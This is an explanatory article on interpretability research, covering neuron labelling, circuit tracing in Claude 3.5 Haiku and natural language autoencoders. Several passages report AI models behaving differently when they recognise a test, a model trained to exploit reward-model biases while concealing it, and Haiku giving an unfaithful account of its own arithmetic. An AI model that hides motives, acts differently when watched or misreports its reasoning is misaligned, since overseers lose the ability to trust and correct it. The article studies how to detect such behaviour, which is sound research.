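Even if every neuron had a perfect description that took one second to read, reading the descriptions of the neurons that matter for a single token would take about four hours in the smallest Gemma model and more than three days in the largest. A network can therefore move further beyond the limit of human comprehensibility even if each neuron stays equally easy to read.

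The study also suggests that Goodfire's model is somewhat less than 92.2% sparse. Tigges and colleagues left one always-on expert untouched. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Tigges and colleagues' rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

These numbers are consistent with Cammarata's 90%, since a model can need many neurons even if each has only one job. As of late November 2026, inneratom-ai was planning a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

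### Potts, Hilton and Cammarata's reply

*Media Monitor* reports that several researchers found the reaction to the essay overblown. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall outlook.

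Potts's first point fits the essay's language-model figures better than the InceptionV1 experiments, where Cammarata changed the architecture and saw the neurons change. Later work by Goodfire and by Shone and Dunlap provides some evidence for the claim about language models, although nobody outside Goodfire has yet confirmed the 90% figure.

Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. According to *Media Monitor*, he accepts that the good news has limits and isn't a full solution. He also accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

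Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Cammarata's work particularly interested Altman. But the essay also undercuts an approach Goodfire used to promote. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's chief executive described breakthroughs in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders.

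### A list of parts is not an account of the machine

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles for which someone can name a main job. Hilton's is the share of the model's inner workings that anyone can explain. There is no agreed unit for measuring that, so the 0.01% is best read as "almost nothing".

Naming what a neuron responds to gives only behavioural understanding of one small part of the network. A person can then predict when the neuron will fire, but not what the rest of the network does as a result. For example, some activations of the "Titanic" neuron looked unrelated to the ship because the labelling tool considered only the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

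Mechanistic understanding also requires understanding the connections, which are harder to follow than the parts. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent related concepts, so people can still read the fact, but not from a single neuron.

Some of what a network represents may not be in single neurons. Linsefors expects little superposition in neurons but thinks something like it occurs in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* says that models represent the days of the week as points on a loop. A position on a loop takes at least two numbers to specify, so a person who looked at one number at a time could miss the loop.

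In 2019 Olah's group wanted to go much further than naming neurons and turn a network into code that people could read, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel. Gabriel Goh, a member of the group, suggested that this code should be able to replace the network without affecting its final accuracy. Neuron descriptions are still far from meeting that standard. When Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and simulated it from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage, and only for strong activations. Errors would probably add up if they replaced thousands of neurons at once.

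The neurons that nobody can describe may also matter more than their number suggests. If 2–4% of poles were unexplained in a model the size of the largest Gemma, that would be roughly 50,000 to 110,000 poles, and they might well include any alien concepts of the kind Olah predicted. Rare inputs are a similar problem, because a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this work partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in just such unexpected situations.

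## Modular addition and Claude 3.5 Haiku: how far researchers can trace a computation

Understanding a network mechanistically requires tracing how its parts work together to turn an input into an output. Researchers have done this almost completely for a small network that does modular addition, but have traced only fragments of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

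In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that does modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The network adds numbers from 0 to 112, and the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 comes to 37.

The network is a transformer, like today's language models, but it has only one layer, 512 neurons and roughly 227,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised these and got most other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

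The network had found a method that works for sums it had never seen. Nanda and colleagues worked out the steps from its weights and activations:

1. The network turns each number n into an angle of 360° × k × n ÷ 113, where k is a whole number called a frequency. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
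3. For each possible answer c, it takes the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the angle for c. The cosine is 1 if the angles match and lower if they don't.
4. It does this at several frequencies at once, adds up the cosines for each c, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

The network the researchers studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, leaving out full turns, 100 becomes 140.2° and 50 becomes 70.1°. These add up to 210.3°, which is also the angle for 37. The network never computes 100 + 50 = 150, and it doesn't have to subtract 113 because 113 corresponds to exactly 14 full turns.

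One frequency isn't enough, though. The angle for 45 is 207.1°, so close to the right one that the cosine is 0.998. The other frequencies separate the two answers. If all five have equal weight, the totals for four possible answers are:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **5.00** |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
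| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 53. The waves agree completely only at 37.

### Replacing the network with its explanation

To test whether this account matched what the network actually computes, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the formulas that were supposed to describe them. A formula with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well. When the researchers used the formula's values in place of those neurons' activations, log loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

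They also found that the loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output. When they kept the five and removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts that the explanation left out had been making the predictions slightly worse. They then blocked the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines from the neurons to the output. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (4.73).

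This is about as good as evidence for an explanation gets. By measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, the researchers also found that the method began forming around pass 1,400, which the network's behaviour had hidden. Accuracy on new sums jumped thousands of passes later, while the network was losing what it had memorised.

The explanation has some gaps. The remaining 79 neurons fit the formula less well, and the five frequencies leave 5% of the variance in the output unexplained. The explanation also doesn't cover every network that can add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings lead to different circuits for the same task.

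The task was also unusually well suited to explanation, because one line of arithmetic gives every right answer. Suzuki and Wang's theorem on explanation length therefore does not rule out a short and complete explanation.

Even when a task is easy, people may lack the concept they need to understand how a network does it. Networks can also learn to multiply on such a clock, and earlier analyses suggested that they used nearly all frequencies at once, with no readable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds the pattern by writing each number as a power. On a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. So 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, and their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying numbers means adding their exponents, which the network does with angles, as before. Described this way, the network uses few frequencies and its neurons fall into clear groups. Earlier analyses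 missed this structure because they used the wrong description.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If someone understands a network, they should be able to prove how accurate it is without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure of understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

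The networks all work in much the same way. Transformers have a component called attention, which sets how much each position in the text contributes to the next step. Here, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. With the input 12, 40, 41, 7, nearly all the weight goes to 40 and 41, and the network copies 41, which has the most.

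Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They also counted "unexplained dimensions", the values someone would still have to look up in the network after accepting an explanation of how it works.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
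|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Separate the network's three paths | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, but ignoring which parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof is four million times shorter than the first because it only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The researchers prove that if a network gets the relevant ones right, it gets the others right too.

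The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee falls because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length, but the one that uses more knowledge of the network gives a guarantee twice as high. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of the same length, and the guarantee tended to be higher when the simple description was more faithful to a network's attention.

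*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a tension between accuracy and simplicity, in which a good explanation improves one without giving up the other. A vague explanation can't score well on this measure, because nobody can derive a number from it. But the measure also penalizes explanations that are right about the usual case. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of 0.01, either positive or negative. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is around 0.1. A proof that can't rule out that all the errors have the same sign has to allow for a total of 1.

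In one of the proofs, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel. If so, people may understand roughly how a large network works and still be unable to prove much about it.

### A more readable copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace some of its computations, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to a range of prompts.

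The researchers trace a more readable copy of Haiku, called the replacement model, instead of Haiku itself. In this copy, a transcoder takes the place of the neurons. A transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what neurons do instead of rewriting their activations. It receives the same input as a layer of neurons and is trained to produce the same output using only a few features from a long list. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

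The copy is far from perfect. On a test that left out the easiest tokens, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time. The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt by reusing the original's attention patterns and adding *error terms*, which supply whatever difference remains between the copy and the original. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output, but only on that prompt.

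The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of what contributed to one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one node to another is the first node's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that hardly affect the output. People then group similar features by hand.

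Removing more nodes makes the graph easier to read but less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is the share of the influence on the graph's nodes that the remaining nodes account for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A diagram small enough to take in at a glance leaves out about two-fifths of the explanation, and even one with 236 nodes is incomplete.

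### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which is a good comparison with modular addition. Haiku works along several paths at once. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, and there a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

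The researchers checked this by suppressing features in Haiku. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 9, it answered 91, though the same reasoning would predict 92. The diagram therefore shows real paths but doesn't exactly predict the effects of disturbing them.

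When asked how it got 95, Haiku produced an explanation that used the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Nothing in the graph resembles that method, so the explanation is unfaithful, but a user would have no reason to doubt it.

Researchers also traced how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test whether Haiku had simply memorised the answer, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

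### Error terms and missing attention

The corrected copy matches Haiku's output perfectly because its error terms are defined to make up any difference, so the match is little evidence of how much of Haiku anyone has explained. The reconstruction error of Haiku's transcoder averaged about 22%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that removing certain error terms from feature graphs severely disrupts the model, so the readable part can't reproduce the model's behavior without them.

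On unusual prompts, the error terms can dominate. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Someone checking a model for safety would particularly want to understand how it handles prompts like this one.

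The graphs also leave out how attention selects which parts of the text to use. When Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer to a feature on the text after "(B)" but doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The researchers used other methods to find features that seem to mark correct answers, but much of the mechanism is still unclear.

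Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms, and the examples they published are the successes. A practiced researcher can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Anthropic put the time at a few hours for a prompt of tens of words.

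Each graph explains one token. At one to two hours per graph, one person would need three to six months to cover every token of a 500-token answer. This is an upper estimate, because many tokens are uninteresting and neighbouring ones share mechanisms. Even so, it is far less than the million years it would take to trace such an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model by hand.

### What grew between the two networks

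The modular addition network repeats one mechanism at five frequencies. Haiku used several different mechanisms to add two numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features that were prominent in two-digit addition. Some of this variety may come from the method. The researchers mention that Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of clock-like addition in language models, and they accept that features may not be the shortest description of what Haiku does.

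Haiku's mechanisms also depend on context. In the small network, a neuron does the same thing on every input, because every input is a sum. Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before Haiku predicts the year. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to Texas law, which is irrelevant there but could be crucial in another prompt. The researchers also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. An explanation of how Haiku completes one prompt therefore may not apply to another, even if the output is the same.

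The unexplained part of Haiku's computation differs from that of the modular addition network in kind as well as size. When Nanda and colleagues removed what they hadn't explained, the network performed better. Haiku's unexplained part contributes to the model's output, and nobody can say what it contains. This is the most serious difference. More labour or better software can deal with a large number of mechanisms, but a safety check is of limited use if the dangerous mechanism might be in the part that nobody can read. Lindsey and colleagues say their method would very likely miss important computations of this kind.

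Haiku may be harder to explain partly because it learned to add while learning everything else in its training text, and not only because it is larger. The small network learned only addition. A network as large as Haiku but trained only on sums might be much easier to explain.

### Tracing in 2026

Work published in 2026 has extended attribution graphs to new kinds of models, but a single graph still covers very little. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces a four-billion-parameter model that takes in both images and text. The method relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces models that generate images by gradually removing noise, and each graph explains only one feature at one position and one step of that process.

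Memory also limits how much researchers can trace. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential features in a graph. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to judge whether code written by a model is correct, keeps 8,192 and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, or less than half a page. Current models routinely process thousands of words.

The most promising change is automating the reading of graphs. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that automatically groups the parts of a graph and writes descriptions of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues had mostly done this by hand after finding that no automated method was good enough. Automation could save many hours per prompt, but it doesn't by itself recover anything the graph left out.

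### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up aiming for complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his team wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own, and that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach. They gave several reasons:

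- Methods that break activations into features leave a large error, which shows no sign of going away.
- When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the part did.
- Models now reason at length, use tools and act over many turns, which makes the computation to be explained much larger.
- Models designed to be readable from the start show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best ones.

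The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It kept improving the autoencoders' scores at reconstructing activations without learning whether they were useful. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that when the team tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simpler tools at detecting or changing a concept that researchers already had in mind.

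The team's main example of the alternative comes from Anthropic, where researchers corrected a misleading safety test while understanding very little of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed never to misbehave in testing, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

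The announcement is a judgement about where researchers' time is best spent. The team called full reverse engineering one bet among several and didn't rule out that it would work with more time. But the judgement is worth taking seriously, because the team's members had spent years on that approach and Nanda had done most of the work on modular addition.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues for continuing this research. He points out that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass strict tests of faithfulness, and says that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is happening inside a model. The modular addition network supports the second point, since its accuracy on new sums showed no sign of the method forming inside it. A commenter on the team's announcement adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their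 theories, so demanding practical results within ten years might rule out the most important discoveries.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts responds to the worry that faithful explanations will inevitably become too complex to use. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a cell, but lack of access wasn't the main difficulty with Haiku. Biologists also make progress without a complete account of any organism, so the comparison supports further research more strongly than it supports the goal of complete understanding.

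*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both camps are partly right and proposes that researchers train specialised AI assistants to interpret other networks.

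## Natural language autoencoders: AI that describes another model's internal states

Researchers can train one language model to describe another's activations in plain English, instead of breaking the network into parts for people to study. Anyone can read these descriptions, but it is hard to know whether they are true.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons

In May 2023, OpenAI published an early large-scale attempt, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023). It used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2, a much weaker language model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short label, such as "words for bad weather". It then simulated the neuron, using only the label and a passage to estimate how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The closer these estimates were to the real activations,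 the higher the label scored. This resembles the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for people, with an AI in the person's place.

Most labels scored poorly. According to *Model Behavior*, a news article about the project, only about 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or roughly 0.3%, got a highly accurate label. The 1.7% mentioned earlier comes from a less strict measure. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than people's, but that scores rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its labels.

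Even a high score wasn't conclusive. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Bills and colleagues warned that the test can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that merely appears alongside it. If rain and umbrellas always appear together in the test passages, the label "umbrellas" will score well for a rain neuron until someone tests it on a passage about umbrellas on a sunny beach.

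### From activation to text and back

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes the whole state of a model at one token instead of single neurons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from the model they want to understand and make two modified copies of it, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Training repeats these steps:

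1. The original model, which stays unchanged, reads some text. The researchers record its activation at one token in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in a slot where the numbers for a word would normally go, along with a fixed request to describe it. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one in question, reads the description and outputs a list of numbers. It never sees the original activation or the text that produced it.
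4. A program measures the squared distance between this list and the original activation, and adjusts both copies to reduce it.

The whole arrangement is called a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses English text instead of a list of features.

The reconstructor learns by direct correction, because its output can be compared with the original activation. The verbalizer has no known correct description to learn from, so it learns by trial and error. In the versions for openly available models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

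The researchers report reconstruction quality as

score = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0, a reconstructor with an error of 0.3 scores 0.7, and a perfect one scores 1.

This objective doesn't require readable English. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Training on the summaries alone brings the score to about 0.3–0.4, and the full training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

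### A rabbit that became a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Opus ended the second line with "rabbit". They applied the NLA at the end of the first line, before Opus had written any of the second, and the description already contained the word "rabbit" many times. The description also included details that were not in the prompt, such as a request to fix a poem and the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

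To test whether "rabbit" reflected a plan, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Opus's activation at that token. With a large enough change, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The researchers put the success rate at about half, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

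The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made Opus more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus was asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit named no number. A random change of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence that the description captured something Opus was using, but the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

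### Tests on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested them on five tasks with known answers. In these tasks, a grader uses the NLA's description to work out, for example, what kind of text the model was reading. Results improved during training on all three models, sometimes only slightly. On the classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%.

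A language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests can therefore rank NLAs, but they don't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond the text.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained a private code. They shuffled the passages of each description, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the reconstruction score fell only a little each time. These changes should have destroyed any message hidden in the word order or exact phrasing.

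In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found better evidence that descriptions can give a reader new information. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to guess the native language of people who wrote English essays, the period of old books and the age of bloggers. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Its activations evidently held information that it didn't use when asked directly. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so a capable reader would have gained little from the descriptions.

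Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised that it was being tested. These signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested. They appeared in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

These percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. The researchers described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if at least one description referred to a test. On a blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than Claude openly expressed it, so it misses some cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare situations. When they made test prompts more realistic, the percentages tended to fall. Šekrst and Geld object that the same drop would occur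 if the activations only registered that a prompt looked artificial, without any belief about being tested. That objection seems right, although a safety team would want to know about either kind of activation.

### The auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help uncover a hidden motive researchers had planted. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional academic paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so.

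An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to work out why the target behaved strangely. The agent had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting known faults in reward models, not just list the odd behaviours.

| Tools available, without the target's training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| NLA | 12–15% |
| Other interpretability tools, no NLA | under 3% |

In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer and found a description containing a phrase like "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

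The NLA made success at least four times as likely, but the agent still failed about six times in seven. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often found the fictional paper almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them.

The choice of layer also helped. Earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, and the researchers trained their NLA there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network didn't reveal the motive, although they often named individual biases. Someone auditing a model with an unknown motive wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

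### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Many of the statements in NLA descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were right 64% of the time about a text's theme, 28% about people or things and 24% about details. Even the false claims are usually related to the text. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source that wasn't in the passage. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several neighbouring tokens, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and place little weight on any single statement.

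NLAs for openly available models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four that Anthropic had released and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a language model given only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

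One of their examples suggests how both can be true. A passage explained that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gave the singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, and then gave two other surnames. All of these names were wrong, but a reader would still learn from the description that the passage was about someone's real name.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. More training of the same kind may therefore make the descriptions less truthful.

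Researchers have had some success with changes to the training. Lek and colleagues rewarded descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, rather than for leading to one good guess, which limited the growth in unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge model could verify against the text. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made claims considerably more accurate, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague.

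The tests of both remedies use claims about the text, which people can check by reading it, but nobody has a comparable way to check a claim about what the model was planning.

### Asking questions of an activation

Researchers don't choose what an NLA's verbalizer describes, but they can put specific questions to an activation oracle, a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo, which had to help a user guess the word "tree" without using it. The oracle revealed both the secret word and the aim of the game.

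Asking an oracle questions is convenient for someone who already has a suspicion. But training the oracle requires example questions with known answers, and nobody has those for the most interesting questions about a model's plans. The wording of a question can also lead the oracle to an answer. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written entirely in English, and the NLA's descriptions contained references to Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they probably wouldn't have thought to ask about this, and that an oracle asked whether the user was Russian might have guessed.

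When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction, and the oracles confidently invented answers. Their training method was minimal, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable.

Another problem, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as a person would after reading the text. A correct answer then reveals little about what the model was doing. NLAs have the same problem, and their descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word.

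### Agents that run experiments

AI can also form a hypothesis about part of a model and test it, as a researcher would. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from Claude Opus 4.1. Its task was to work out what each component does in circuits that people had already located in small language models.

One of the circuits completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent looked at initial results for a component, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish them. For example, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to find out whether a component responded only to sentences about giving. It could also swap in a component's output from another prompt and measure how the answer changed. On average, the agent used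 4.5 rounds and 14 experiments or other tool calls per component.

Its conclusions often matched those published by human researchers, but so did Opus 4.1's when it received a fixed set of results and interpreted them in a single pass. Being free to design experiments brought no consistent benefit.

Haklay and colleagues also found that agreement with published work is a poor test. Opus 4.1 seemed to have memorised the published answer for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial clues. The published answers were also sometimes wrong. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary passages it attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

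*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that test feature labels on new prompts and then revise them. One feature was originally labeled as being about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responded to informal French.

Overall, a revised label ranked first for 64–83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. But up to four revised labels competed with one original, and if all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. The French example is therefore a better argument for testing labels than these percentages.

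### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false explanation

A description is scored on how closely the activation reconstructed from it matches the original, so it can score well by identifying the activation even if some of what it says is false. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description which says that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, deleting the second, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little or no effect on the score.

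*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested a version of this by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One started from Claude's honest guesses about what the model was thinking, and the other from deliberately false ones. Claude then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible given the text.

| Starting descriptions | Final reconstruction score | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
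|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The scores are nearly the same, even though the second NLA's claims are almost all implausible. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when everything else was false. An NLA trained only on the part of each description about the last token scored 0.67, so a few true words may account for most of the reconstruction.

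In another experiment, the researchers ended every starting description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Training removed the sentence within 100 rounds because it was the same in every description, so it didn't help distinguish one internal state from another. A false claim can survive training if it does help with this.

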